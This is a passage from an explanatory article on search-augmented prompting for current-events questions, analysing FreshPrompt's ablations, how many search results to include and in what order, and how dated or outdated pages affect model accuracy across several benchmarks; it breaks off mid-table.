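The comparison favours FreshPrompt somewhat. Vu and colleagues tested Self-Ask with its original worked examples, whereas FreshPrompt's demonstrations came from FreshQA, the same collection as the test questions, and included false premises. Self-Ask might have done better with examples from FreshQA, especially on false-premise questions, where GPT-3.5 with Self-Ask scored half as much as GPT-3.5 alone. Even so, this probably would not have closed the 28-point gap between the two methods with GPT-4.

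Vu and colleagues repeated the main test in February 2024 with updated questions and newer models. This time FreshEval did the marking, under relaxed scoring:

| Model | All questions, no search | All questions, FreshPrompt | Fast-changing, no search | Fast-changing, FreshPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.0 | 80.6 | 26.0 | 67.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 39.2 | 73.8 | 17.3 | 59.1 |
| Llama-2 70B | 36.8 | 53.8 | 12.6 | 25.2 |

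The open models (ones anyone can download) Mixtral and Llama-2 performed about equally well without search, but with FreshPrompt Mixtral was 20 points ahead and not far behind GPT-4. A model's score without search is evidently a poor guide to how well it will use search results. Llama-2 did worse partly because it could take in only about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it received 5 records per question while the others received 15.

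Llama-2's score on false-premise questions rose from 40.3% to 76.6%, close to GPT-4's 79.8%, but its score on valid questions rose only from 35.6% to 46.3%. The demonstrations may have helped it more with objecting to a question than with finding an answer in the records.

### Which parts of the prompt matter

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. Vu and colleagues ran several with GPT-4 in 2023:

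| Version of the prompt | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard FreshPrompt | 75.6 | 77.8 |
| No answer box | 74.2 | 76.2 |
| No answer box, related questions or other extras | 72.4 | 74.8 |
| Snippets only, without source, date, title or highlighting | 74.8 | 77.6 |
| 15 demonstrations instead of 5 | 74.6 | 77.2 |
| Longer answers in the demonstrations | 73.0 | 77.8 |

None of these changes lowers accuracy much. On 500 questions, removing the answer box leads to 7 fewer correct answers under strict scoring, and removing the other extras as well leads to 16 fewer in total. Even the drop of 16 could be due to chance if more than about 66 questions were answered correctly in only one of the two runs. Relaxed scores fall by similar amounts, so the extras probably have a small real benefit. Under strict scoring, accuracy on fast-changing questions falls slightly more, from 59.2% to 54.4%.

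FreshPrompt may still work well with search engines that don't provide answer boxes. The version with no extras scored 72.4%, although Vu and colleagues worried that the method might perform worse without answer boxes. Ordinary search results therefore seem to provide most of the necessary information.

The metadata in the records also made little difference. With snippets alone, still sorted by date, GPT-4 lost less than one point. Dates may still be useful, because the software used them to sort and delete records before it hid the metadata from the model. Many snippets also mention a year in their text.

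Increasing the number of demonstrations from 5 to 15 didn't help, and each one includes its own records, which take up space that could hold more evidence. The experiments didn't test GPT-4 without demonstrations, so they don't show whether the first five were necessary.

Short demonstrations are the safer choice for most purposes. When the demonstrations had longer answers, strict accuracy fell by 2.6 points while relaxed accuracy stayed the same. GPT-4 found the right main answer as often as before, but it copied the wordier style and added more wrong claims. Scores on multi-hop questions fell from 66.7% to 60.2% under strict scoring and from 67.6% to 65.7% under relaxed scoring, which doesn't support Vu and colleagues' impression from reading the replies that longer demonstrations may help with complex questions. Strict accuracy on false-premise questions did improve, from 71.0% to 74.2%,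 perhaps because it takes a few sentences to explain what is wrong with a question.

### Asking the model to check the premise

False-premise questions are a particular problem for search-augmented prompting. If a user asks which round Djokovic lost in at the 2022 Australian Open, the search will return pages about him and the tournament, and the model has to detect that he never played.

Vu and colleagues tried adding the sentence "Please check if the question contains a valid premise before answering" between the question and the word "answer:". This made both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 better at false-premise questions and worse at valid ones. Under strict scoring, GPT-4 gained 6.4 points on false-premise questions and lost 2.9 on valid ones, while GPT-3.5 gained 23.4 points and lost 35.4.

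Whether the instruction is worth adding depends on how many false-premise questions users ask. Let f be the share of questions with a false premise, g the gain on those questions and l the loss on valid ones, both in percentage points. The overall change in accuracy is

f·g − (1 − f)·l

This is positive when f is greater than l/(g + l). For GPT-4 under strict scoring, the break-even share is 2.9/(6.4 + 2.9), or about 31%. For GPT-3.5 it is 35.4/(23.4 + 35.4), or about 60%. The same calculation works for relaxed scoring:

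| Model and scoring | False-premise questions | Valid questions | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, strict | 71.0 → 77.4 | 77.1 → 74.2 | 31% |
| GPT-4, relaxed | 75.0 → 86.3 | 78.7 → 76.3 | 18% |
| GPT-3.5, strict | 36.3 → 59.7 | 62.5 → 27.1 | 60% |
| GPT-3.5, relaxed | 41.1 → 63.7 | 68.9 → 33.5 | 61% |

About a quarter of FreshQA's questions have false premises. For GPT-4, that is below the break-even share for strict scoring but above the one for relaxed scoring, so the instruction lowered its overall strict score slightly, from 75.6% to 75.0%, and raised its relaxed score from 77.8% to 78.8%. For GPT-3.5, a quarter is far below the break-even share, and its overall strict score dropped from 56.0% to 35.2%.

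FreshQA contains so many false premises because its makers wanted to test for them. For questions that people ask of their own accord, Vu and colleagues cite CREPE, a collection of 8,400 Reddit questions, 25% of which human annotators found to contain false premises. Reddit users may ask more confused or speculative questions than people using a search engine, so the share among questions put to an ordinary assistant could well be lower. If it is below 18%, the instruction would have lowered GPT-4's accuracy under either scoring rule.

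The 31% is rough because it rests on a net gain of 8 false-premise questions and a net loss of 11 valid ones. The break-even share would be 17% if GPT-4 had lost 5 valid questions and 41% if it had lost 17. GPT-3.5's result is much more reliable because its changes were so large.

The formula also weights all mistakes equally. Accepting a false premise can do more harm than getting a valid question wrong, such as when someone asks how long to take a medicine that a doctor should never have prescribed. If accepting a false premise is w times as bad, the instruction does more good than harm when f is greater than l/(w·g + l). With w = 3, the break-even shares under strict scoring fall to about 13% for GPT-4 and 34% for GPT-3.5. A service that handles risky questions might reasonably use the check with GPT-4, but it would be hard to justify with GPT-3.5.

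GPT-3.5 probably lost so much because it began to reject valid questions. Its score on never-changing questions, where it had been most reliable, fell from 80.2% to 38.9%. GPT-4's score on the same questions fell only from 94.4% to 89.7%.

The model may also check the premise against its memory instead of the search results. The sample prompt in the appendix ends with the question "By how many seats do Republicans currently control the United States Senate?" In April 2023 this had a false premise, because Democrats held the majority. The question became valid after Republicans won control in the 2024 election, but a model with a 2023 cutoff that relied on its training would wrongly reject it. The original instruction doesn't explicitly tell the model to check the premise against the evidence in the prompt, and adding this may help.

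Both models are now old, and the difference between them shows how much the effect depends on the model. Anyone using the instruction with a current model should remeasure g and l on both valid and false-premise questions, then compare the break-even share with the mix in a sample of real user questions.

### What later systems kept

The record format has stayed in use more than the rest of the recipe. *Open Deep Search* (Alzubi, Brooks and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source search system that takes its format from FreshPrompt. For each search result, the system gives the model the title, the web address, a description and the date if there is one. This is close to the original record without the highlighted words.

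Open Deep Search changes what happens before and after that step. FreshPrompt sends the question to Google word for word, but Open Deep Search first has a model rewrite it in several ways. If someone asks how to make their internet faster, the new versions might cover a stronger Wi-Fi signal, more bandwidth or lower latency. Alzubi and colleagues found this rewriting crucial for getting a good range of results.

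The system also opens the top pages instead of relying on snippets. It splits each page into passages, scores them for relevance to the question and adds the best ones to the prompt. In the board game prize example, this could have solved the problem of the two names, because the full BoardGameWire article explains that Dito! is the German edition of JinxO.

The prompt can also include an instruction to prefer reliable sources, such as government agencies and universities, when the search results conflict. FreshPrompt relies on recency instead, and the two rules can favor different answers. In the sample prompt above, the only official source is the jury's announcement from 2025, while a trade news site and a retailer's magazine report the current winner. A model that put reliability first might choose the outdated answer, so a rule about sources should apply only to pages that describe the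 same point in time.

FreshPrompt puts the same five demonstrations before every question. The first version of Open Deep Search instead picks the demonstrations most similar to the question from a set of 200. Alzubi and colleagues had volunteers write these demonstrations, which show a model reasoning and using tools step by step, and report that they improved the system substantially.

Open Deep Search scored well on two public tests, but its results are weak evidence of how good the record format is. With the open model DeepSeek-R1, the first version scored 56.7% on FRAMES, a set of 824 multi-hop questions about facts in Wikipedia, and the second scored 75.3%. The versions differ mainly in how the model reasons and calls its tools, so that seems to matter a lot. Without search, DeepSeek-R1 is reported to score 82.4% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge on which GPT-4o got 37.5%, but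 only 30.1% on FRAMES. These two scores look doubtful and may have been swapped. Neither test focuses on recent events.

FreshPrompt may have influenced commercial products. Vu and colleagues write on their project page that their data and method inspired, or were used to develop, Google's Gemini, Perplexity's online models, You.com and a system from Contextual AI. This is their own account, and it doesn't distinguish the influence of the prompt format from that of the FreshQA questions, which a company could use for testing without adopting any part of the recipe.

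## How many results to include, and in what order

An extra search result may contain the answer, but it may also be outdated, irrelevant or wrong. FreshPrompt gave GPT-4 ten records by default. Vu and colleagues also tried other numbers and orders. Later experiments tested newer models with much longer prompts.

### One, five, ten or fifteen records

GPT-4 answered the 500 FreshQA test questions four times, with a different limit on the number of records each time. These are the percentages of replies that passed strict scoring:

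| Records | All questions | Fast-changing | Slow-changing | Never-changing | False-premise | Gain per added record (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.4 | 40.0 | 55.2 | 87.3 | 62.9 | – |
| 5 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 69.6 | 90.5 | 66.1 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 75.6 | 59.2 | 77.6 | 94.4 | 71.0 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 77.6 | 60.8 | 78.4 | 96.0 | 75.0 | 0.4 |

The last column is the rise in the overall score divided by the number of records added. From one record to five, for example, it is (70.6 − 61.4)/4, or 2.3 points. The benefit shrinks quickly. Going from one record to five brought 46 more correct answers, from five to ten brought 25, and from ten to fifteen brought 10. Relaxed scores also rose by less each time, from 67.2% to 74.2%, 77.8% and 79.0%.

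GPT-4 scored 28.6% without search and 33 points higher with a single record, which is two thirds of the total gain with 15 records. Part of that 33-point gain comes from the demonstrations, which the model without search did not get.

The best number of records depends on the type of question. On fast-changing questions, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 60.8%, with most of the gain coming from the first five records. Accuracy on slow-changing questions levelled off after 10, while accuracy on false-premise and multi-hop questions was still rising at 15. Going from 10 to 15 records added 10 correct answers, of which five were on false-premise questions, four on multi-hop questions and one on a one-hop question. This makes sense, because a multi-hop question may need facts from two different pages, and the page that exposes a false premise may not be one of the newest.

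The gain from 5 records to 10 is almost certainly real, since chance could explain it only if more than about 160 of the 500 questions changed between right and wrong. The gain from 10 to 15 is less certain, since chance could explain it if more than about 26 questions changed.

This test changes the age of the records as well as their number, because FreshPrompt keeps only the newest records and a lower limit always removes the oldest. Vu and colleagues don't say which record the one-record version used, but under this rule it would be the newest, which may not be Google's top result. If it was the newest, the added records that helped raise GPT-4's score from 61.4% to 77.6% were all at least as old as that first one.

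Older records can also do harm. In the Spiel des Jahres example, a limit of one result would have worked better than a limit of five, because it would have kept a report that JinxO won and removed all three reports about the previous winner. The scores suggest that such cases are a minority.

A cleaner test would compare the newest five records with Google's top five. It would also help to test larger numbers, such as 30 or 50, because a search with the default settings gives GPT-4 at most 18 records.

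### Sorting by date, by rank or at random

To test the order, Vu and colleagues used the snippets-only version of the prompt:

| Order of the snippets | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| By date, with the newest last | 74.8 | 77.6 |
| By Google's rank, with the top result last | 74.0 | 77.6 |
| Random | 72.4 | 75.4 |

The paper's text reports an advantage over random order of up to 2.2 points under both scoring rules. That matches the relaxed scores, but the strict scores in the paper's table differ by 2.4 points, or 12 questions out of 500.

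GPT-4 got 12 more questions right with date order than with random order. Whether that difference could be chance depends on n, the number of questions it got right with only one of the two orders. The margin of error on the difference is about 1.96 × √n questions, which is smaller than 12 only if n is below about 37, a little over 7% of the questions.

The published scores don't establish whether date order was better, because the paper doesn't report how many answers changed between right and wrong when the order of the results changed. The scores for each question type imply that at least 14 did. If the number was close to 14, date order really was better. If it was 50, the margin of error would be about 14 questions, and the gap could easily be chance.

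The breakdown by question type gives another reason for caution. With results in date order, the model correctly answered six more slow-changing questions, five more false-premise questions and two more fast-changing questions than with random order, but one fewer never-changing question. Sorting by date should matter most on fast-changing questions, so a gain of two out of 125 is disappointing. Date order and Google's order produced the same number of correct answers on valid questions, so date order's overall lead of four over Google's order came entirely from false-premise questions.

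It is also unclear whether the three versions contained the same snippets. If the software ordered the records before keeping the last ten, date order would have kept the newest ten and random order a random ten. The gap would then partly reflect which records GPT-4 was given.

Vu and colleagues didn't try putting the newest record first, so their experiment doesn't show that the end of the prompt is the best place for it. Putting it last is still a sensible default, since it takes no extra work and there is no sign that it does harm.

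### The middle of a long prompt

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models given many documents made better use of those at the beginning and end of the prompt than of those in between, an effect called "lost in the middle". An early version of the FreshPrompt paper cites recent findings by Liu, probably these, as a reason for putting the newest records last.

In *SEALQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in newer models. SealQA's questions are designed to bring up misleading search results. Its long-prompt version, LongSeal, has 254 questions, each with one page that contains or implies the answer (the gold evidence) and up to 50 pages that look relevant but don't help.

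To find the unhelpful pages, the researchers collected Google results for the question and three related queries, and some pages from before 2023. They then had GPT-4o-mini remove any page that might reveal the answer. Some of the remaining pages are distractors, which support a wrong answer. Each model received the question, the gold evidence and 12, 20 or 30 of the unhelpful pages, and the researchers varied the position of the gold evidence.

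Pham and colleagues found no clear drop in accuracy when the gold evidence was in the middle of the results. GPT-4.1-mini did about equally well wherever the evidence was, even with 30 unhelpful pages around it. Llama-4-Scout did slightly better when the evidence came later. The results for two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.2-11B, are less informative. With 30 unhelpful pages and the gold evidence first, they answered only about 4% and 2% of the questions correctly, which left almost no room for a drop.

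A later test had a similar result. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) introduce a set of fixed prompts, TREKBENCH-CTRL. To test the effect of position, they gave GPT-5.4-mini the gold evidence and up to 20 outdated distractors, which are real web pages from before the answer changed. The model got 59.4% of 64 questions right with the gold evidence at the beginning, 57.8% with it in the middle and 60.9% with it at the end.

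Those scores correspond to 38, 37 and 39 correct answers out of 64, and none of the differences is statistically significant. The smallest p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if position had no effect) is 0.625. The test gives that value when three answers change in one direction and one in the other, so moving the gold evidence from the middle to the end seems to have changed only four answers. But the margin of error on that comparison is about 6 points, so putting the evidence at the end could still give a real advantage of several points, too small to detect reliably with this many questions.

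The position of a result therefore seems to matter much less than it did in 2023, at least for the stronger models. Someone building a search prompt today will probably gain more from choosing the right pages than from arranging them.

### Adding pages that don't help

LongSeal also shows what happens when the number of unhelpful pages grows. These are the percentages of correct answers when the gold evidence came first:

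| Model | 12 unhelpful pages | 20 unhelpful pages | 30 unhelpful pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 32.7 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 10.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| *Average prompt length (tokens)* | *27,600* | *54,500* | *70,100* |

With extra pages, GPT-4o-mini's correct answers fell from about 61 to 10, a drop too large to be chance. GPT-4.1-mini lost only about 8, which could be chance if more than about 17 of its answers changed. Extra pages evidently harm some models much more than others, even when both are small models from the same company.

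The weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.2-11B, can both take in 128,000 tokens, and almost 97% of the prompts with 30 unhelpful pages fit within that limit. A model can evidently fail to find the right page even when the whole prompt fits. The total amount of text may matter as much as the number of pages, because the average prompt almost doubled in length between 12 and 20 unhelpful pages.

LongSeal questions are still hard when all the unhelpful pages are removed. Given only the gold evidence, GPT-4.1 got 48.0% right and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, got 56.7%. For a large share of the questions, the main difficulty is working out the answer from the right page, which a shorter list of results wouldn't fix.

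In the TREKBENCH-CTRL test, the number of distractors made no clear difference. Hu and colleagues kept the gold evidence in the middle and gave GPT-5.4-mini different numbers of outdated pages:

| Outdated distractors | Correct answers (of 64) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 62.5% |
| 10 | 37 | 57.8% |
| 15 | 39 | 60.9% |
| 20 | 37 | 57.8% |

A test of all four scores together shows no sign of a steady decline (p = 0.534). The published test statistic implies that only 10 to 12 of the 64 questions were right in some runs and wrong in others. But the margin of error on the difference between 5 and 20 distractors could still be as much as 10 points, so a moderate loss is possible, though a collapse like GPT-4o-mini's is ruled out.

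Having any distractors may matter more than whether there are 5 or 20. On the full set of 144 questions, GPT-5.4-mini scored 70.8% with the gold evidence alone and 64.6% with outdated distractors added. This net loss of nine questions could be chance if more than about 21 answers switched between right and wrong.

The result also applies only to outdated pages. When every distractor is older than the gold evidence, a model can find the right page by choosing the newest, and this works as well with 20 distractors as with 5. Hu and colleagues found much larger losses with other kinds of distractor, discussed in the next section.

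### When more results help

FreshPrompt's results and LongSeal's seem to conflict, since extra results helped GPT-4 in one and hurt most models in the other. A simple calculation reconciles them. Let c be the share of questions for which at least one result contains the answer, and r the share of those questions that the model gets right. Leaving aside questions that the model can answer without the results, its accuracy is

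c × r

Adding results can raise c, because one of the new pages may contain the missing answer. It can also lower r, because the model has more text to read and more wrong answers to reject. More results help when the rise in c outweighs the fall in r.

Suppose that five results contain the answer to 80% of the questions and the model gets 90% of those right. Its accuracy is 72%. With ten results, the answer might be included for 90% of the questions, and the model might get 86% of those right, which gives about 77%. With thirty, the answer might be included for only 93%, and the model might get 75% of those right, so accuracy drops to about 70%. These figures are invented, but the pattern is likely whenever a search engine ranks its results well, because most of the answers will then be near the top of the list.

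In LongSeal, every prompt contains the gold evidence, so c is always 100% and extra pages can only lower r. In FreshPrompt's test, an extra record could also raise c by supplying an answer that the prompt would otherwise lack. A FreshPrompt record is also a short snippet with a few labels, while a LongSeal page averages over 2,000 tokens, so fifteen snippets contain far less text than twelve full pages.

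The most relevant recent test of real searches is Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026), which compares two settings of You.com's search service. The standard setting returns up to 5 web results and 5 news results per search, and the wide setting returns up to 20 of each. Braintrust, which sells software for testing AI systems, recommends You.com in the article but doesn't say whether You.com had any part in the work. Any bias toward You.com matters less for this comparison, because both settings use its service.

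The design is reasonably sound. Four models answered the same 1,329 questions about news events in both settings, with the same instructions and a limit of five searches per question. Braintrust compared the answers question by question and adjusted its statistics for testing four models at once. With the wide setting, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 3.2 points and DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 2.4, although DeepSeek's gain is barely statistically significant. GLM-5.2 gained 2.2 points and GPT-5.6 Terra gained 1.2, but those differences could be due to chance.

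Returning four times as many results rarely brought in a missing answer. The share of questions for which the retrieved text contained the expected answer word for word rose by only 0.5 to 1.2 points, depending on the model. The share of the text that helped answer the question fell by 1.2 to 1.8 points, and the text matched the date of the event less closely. The extra results also repeated each other more. Many news sites publish the same agency report, so ten more results may add very little new information.

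Accuracy rose by about 2.7 points across all four models, but Braintrust estimates that its measurements of the retrieved text and of the models' searches account for only about 30% of the gain. Checking the text for the exact answer misses some useful evidence, such as two numbers the model has to add together, and this may explain part of the rest.

The benefit also varied by subject. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 80.2% on questions about disasters and accidents, but fell from 88.1% to 87.3% on sports questions. Braintrust notes that casualty and damage figures change as a story develops and that sources can disagree, whereas a match report usually states the score. One possible explanation is that seeing more reports helps a model find the current figure. The article gives no margins of error for the wide setting's gains by subject.

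The test has two other weaknesses. Each model answered each question only once per setting, so some of the differences may be ordinary variation between runs. The models also wrote their own queries and could search again, and they made 0.09 to 0.28 fewer searches per question in the wide setting. The settings therefore differed in how often the models searched as well as in the number of results.

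A longer list of results can miss something that a shorter list from a different search would include. For one question, the model had to add the number of service games that the tennis player Carlos Alcaraz lost on his way to the 2022 US Open title to the number of sets he played when he won in 2025. The standard search found both numbers, 24 and 22, and the model correctly answered 46. The wide search returned no passage with the 24, and the model counted 22 twice and answered 44.

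### A working rule

For a prompt made of snippets, ten results is a good starting point, with the newest last. The following adjustments are worth testing:

- **Try 15 if many questions are multi-hop or have false premises.** These accounted for nearly all of FreshPrompt's gain beyond ten. For simple questions about recent events, five may be almost as good.
- **Use fewer results if the prompt contains full pages.** Five is a reasonable start. A small or old model needs particular care, since GPT-4o-mini lost most of its accuracy between 12 and 20 unhelpful pages.
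- **Remove copies of the same report before counting.** Ten versions of one agency story are effectively one source, and they can make an early error look like a consensus.
- **Check a sample of wrong answers.** If none of the results contained the answer, more results or a better query may help. If one of them did, adding more will probably make things worse.

The starting point of ten results comes from testing GPT-4 with one search engine in 2023. Newer models may be able to use longer lists, but the later tests don't provide a new number. LongSeal's questions are much harder than those most people ask, TREKBENCH-CTRL's test of quantity covers only outdated distractors, and Braintrust's models could search more than once.

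Choosing between two similar settings also requires a large test. If about 6% of answers change, as seems to have happened when Hu and colleagues moved the gold evidence from the middle to the end, a test needs about 600 questions to bring the margin of error down to 2 points. With only 50 questions, the margin would be about 7 points, which is larger than FreshPrompt's gain from using ten records instead of five. If a small test finds no clear difference, the shorter list is better because it is cheaper to run.

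## Dating the results and preferring the newest

A search about something that has changed often returns both the old answer and the new one. If the prompt gives today's date and the date of each result, the model can tell how old each result is and drop claims that newer results have replaced. This goes wrong when a date is missing or misleading, or when the newest result answers a different question.

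### How dates help

One RealTimeQA question from June 24, 2022 asked which age group in the United States had begun getting Covid-19 vaccinations "this week". The search returned a November 2021 article about children aged 5 to 11, whose shots were due to start "this week", and a June 23, 2022 article about children under 5. Both seem to fit if the dates are left out. GPT-3 had the dates in its prompt and correctly answered children under 5.

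The prompt needs to include the date of the question as well as the dates of the articles. Without the question's date, the model can identify the newer article but not the week that "this week" refers to.

Even when the prompt gives the dates of both the question and the articles, a model may ignore the gap between them. One question from July 2022 asked which leader had announced his resignation that week. The correct answer was Boris Johnson, but all five articles in the prompt were at least nine months old. GPT-3 answered Andrew Cuomo, the governor of New York, who had announced his resignation in August 2021. Kasai and colleagues suggest that a model should report when it lacks the evidence to answer, so that the software can search again or the user can look elsewhere.

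### The date-insertion test

To measure how much the dates contribute, Kasai and colleagues removed them from the articles, the question or both. The scores, in percent, cover the first six weeks of RealTimeQA:

| Dates in the prompt | Multiple choice | "None of the above" | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and question | 69.3 | 59.8 | 28.7 | 39.4 |
| Articles only | 66.5 | 62.6 | 24.7 | 36.3 |
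| Question only | 67.0 | 57.5 | 28.1 | 38.2 |
| Neither | 65.9 | 61.5 | 28.7 | 38.3 |
| *Closed-book, question dated* | 39.7 | 31.3 | 7.3 | 15.2 |
| *Closed-book, no date* | 45.8 | 38.5 | 9.0 | 15.9 |

The paper concludes that dates almost always help GPT-3 when it has articles to read, but this overstates its results. Compared with using no dates, dating both the articles and the question raised the multiple-choice score by 3.4 points and F1 by 1.1, left exact match unchanged and lowered the "none of the above" score by 1.7. Dating only the articles lowered two of the four scores, and dating only the question lowered three.

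Six weeks of RealTimeQA is only about 180 questions, so the 3.4-point gain is about six answers. The gain could be chance if more than about nine answers changed between the two runs. Adding a date to the question lowered the "none of the above" score whether or not the articles had dates, but with so few questions, that drop may also be chance.

Adding the question's date lowered all four scores when the prompt contained no articles. Kasai and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's training data contained few such dates. The effect may differ for a current model with a later cutoff, but it is worth checking before adding the date to every prompt, including those without search results.

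### When to run the search

Kasai and colleagues also repeated the searches at different times after posting the questions. GPT-3's accuracy stayed high or improved for about 24 hours, then fell substantially. At first, Google was probably still adding articles about the week's events. After that, a growing share of the results were probably about later events, while the questions still referred to "this week".

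The best evidence is the newest from the period the question asks about, which may not be the newest available. The two are the same for a question asked today about today, but they can be very different for a question saved last week or one about "the 2024 champion".

Kasai and colleagues decided against limiting the search to recent pages, an option Google's paid service offered, because some of their questions were about the past and because the right range varies from a week to a year or more. A fixed limit of 30 days, for example, would suit a question about this week's resignations but could remove every good page about an annual prize.

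### What outdated pages do to an answer

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test, with 96,124 questions built from changes to Wikipedia. Software compares monthly copies of each article to find sentences that changed. A small model trained for the purpose discards rewordings that don't change a fact. A larger model then writes a question about each remaining change and records both the current answer and the outdated one.

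For the main tests, they used 10,000 of these questions and three open models, Llama 3.1 in its 70B and 8B versions and Qwen 2.5 7B. The prompt gave the current date and the date each document was last modified, and told the model to give priority to the most current information. In one condition the model read the current passage and two passages that were merely on the same subject. In another, an outdated passage replaced one of those two. These are the percentages of right and wrong answers, with the remainder being replies that the model didn't know:

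| Model | Without an outdated passage: right | Wrong | With an outdated passage: right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 93.0 | 4.3 | 81.1 | 14.1 |
| Llama 8B | 89.4 | 4.9 | 66.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 77.2 | 4.1 | 54.5 | 19.9 |

A single outdated passage lowered the best model's accuracy by 12 points and that of the other two by almost 23. Unhelpful passages did far less harm. Increasing their number from two to six lowered Llama 70B's accuracy by less than half a point. An outdated passage is harder to reject because it is about the very fact being asked for.

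Outdated evidence can also be worse than none. When the search found only the outdated passage, the models tended to repeat it confidently, but they often responded that they didn't know when it found neither the outdated passage nor the current one.

Recognizing that a page is outdated doesn't always prevent this. Ouyang and colleagues checked separately whether each model could identify the current passage as current and the outdated one as outdated. Llama 70B answered wrongly 4% of the time when it got both right, 23% when it recognized only the current passage, and 36% when it recognized only the outdated one. The last rate may be highest because the model, having failed to recognize the current passage as current, treated neither passage as a good source. The two smaller models had nearly the same error rate whether they recognized only the current passage or only the outdated one, so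 the difference may be peculiar to Llama 70B.

Passage order strongly affected accuracy in this test. With only the current and the outdated passage in the prompt, Llama 70B got 90% right when the newer one came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen 7B got 42% right with the newer passage first and 70% with it last. Each model seems to give more weight to one position and to be less accurate when the outdated passage is there. This weakens the case for always putting the newest result last, as FreshPrompt does. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear effect of position in a later test, so newer models may be less sensitive to order, but it is worth trying both orders with a small open model.

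These outdated passages are old versions of the same Wikipedia article, nearly identical to the current one. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that real outdated pages come from many sources and look more varied, which could make them easier or harder to spot.

### Removing old pages before the model reads them

If outdated pages do so much harm, it might seem best to have the search engine push them down the list. Ouyang and colleagues tried this with a formula that lowers a document's score as it gets older. These are the percentages of questions for which the top five results included each kind of document:

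| Search | Current document | Outdated document |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by relevance | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| Ranked by relevance and age | 70.2 | 49.5 |

The formula removed many outdated documents, but also the current one for about 17% of questions. A page with the current answer can be old, because many facts stay the same for years.

A rough calculation suggests that the age penalty lowers accuracy overall. In the earlier formula for accuracy, c × r, the penalty lowers c, because the results contain the answer less often, and raises r, because fewer outdated claims mislead the model. The calculation assumes that the outdated document turns up independently of the current one and that the models do as well as in the three-passage test above. For Llama 70B, ranking by relevance gives 0.871 × 0.825, or about 72% correct, and adding the age penalty gives 0.702 × 0.871, or about 61%. Llama 8B would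 lose between 5 and 6 percentage points and Qwen 7B about 3.

The calculation counts only right answers, so the penalty could still suit a service where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer. A milder formula might also lose fewer current pages. But deleting old results is riskier than leaving them in with their dates.

### Trusting a date too much

A date can also make a page seem better than it is. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of seven models as rerankers, which sort search results by relevance before anyone reads them. Each model first ranked 100 passages for each of 129 queries. Software then added a false publication date to every passage. The last passage was dated January 1, 2025, and each passage above it was dated one year earlier than the one below, so the top passage appeared to date from 1926. The model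 then ranked the list again.

The models reordered the passages even though the text had not changed. The average date of the top ten moved forward by 0.8 years at best (Qwen2.5-72B on one of the two query sets) and 4.8 years at worst (LLaMA3-8B on the other). One passage moved 95 places in GPT-3.5-turbo's ranking. Larger models' rankings usually changed less than those of smaller models from the same company.

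The 4.8-year shift is smaller than it sounds. The false dates are one year apart, so the new top ten had previously ranked an average of 4.8 places lower. If the model had sorted purely by date, the shift would have been 90 years.

Some of the shift may have nothing to do with dates. The top ten passages start with the ten oldest dates, so replacing any of them with a lower-ranked passage makes the top ten look newer. The effect of the dates alone is therefore probably smaller than these figures, but the paper reports no control run in which the models sorted the same list again without dates.

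In a second test, Fang and colleagues showed four open models pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They dated the passage each model preferred 1980 and the other 2025, then asked again. LLaMA3-8B switched its choice on 25% of pairs, LLaMA3-70B on 21%, Qwen2.5-7B on 12% and Qwen2.5-72B on 9%. Choosing the newer of two equally relevant passages may be sensible for news, but the models were asked only about relevance, and someone running a history search would not want this preference.

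Website owners have a reason to exploit a preference for the newest results. Fang and colleagues point out that most page updates are minor and that correcting a typo can be enough to reset the "last updated" date.

### Missing and inaccurate dates

Many pages also have no date or only an approximate one. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) examined 7,553 web pages that AI answers drew on and found no publication time for about 13% of them. Another 40% had a time of exactly midnight, which usually means the site gave only the day.

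*ReGKG-2025* (2026), which rebuilt a missing part of a worldwide news database, found that about 3% of its records had a publication time later than when the software captured the page. Those dates can't all be right, although the page may have changed in between. Comparing the two times also doesn't catch every error, since a page with a false early date would pass.

Knowing the day a result was published is enough for most questions, but not for a score during a match or a death toll on the day of an earthquake, where morning and evening reports may disagree despite having the same date.

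Adding several dates to each result can also mislead a model. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) gave models two conflicting versions of a text, each with its revision time. The models' answers shifted when the date on which someone had collected the text changed, even though the texts and revision times stayed the same. The collection date has no bearing on which version is more current, so it is best to leave such dates out and give one clearly labelled date per result.

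### When the newest page is not the right one

In the *HoH* questions and in LongSeal, nearly all the misleading pages are older than the correct one, so always choosing the newest page works well. Hu and colleagues designed the 144 questions of TREKBENCH-CTRL to remove this shortcut. Besides the outdated pages described earlier, its prompts can contain three other kinds of distractor:

- **Off-target pages** are real pages that answer a slightly different question, such as one about the United States when the question is about the world. Most are newer than the gold evidence.
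- **Republished pages** are outdated pages with a new date and an invented web address.
- **Fabricated pages** are copies of the gold evidence that a language model has edited to support a false answer.

The invented addresses were deliberately suspicious, such as totally-real-news.info. In the hardest condition, the researchers hid the addresses of all the pages, real and false. The number of distractors and the length of the prompt were broadly similar throughout. These are the percentages of correct answers:

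| Pages in the prompt besides the gold evidence | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 70.1 | 64.2 |
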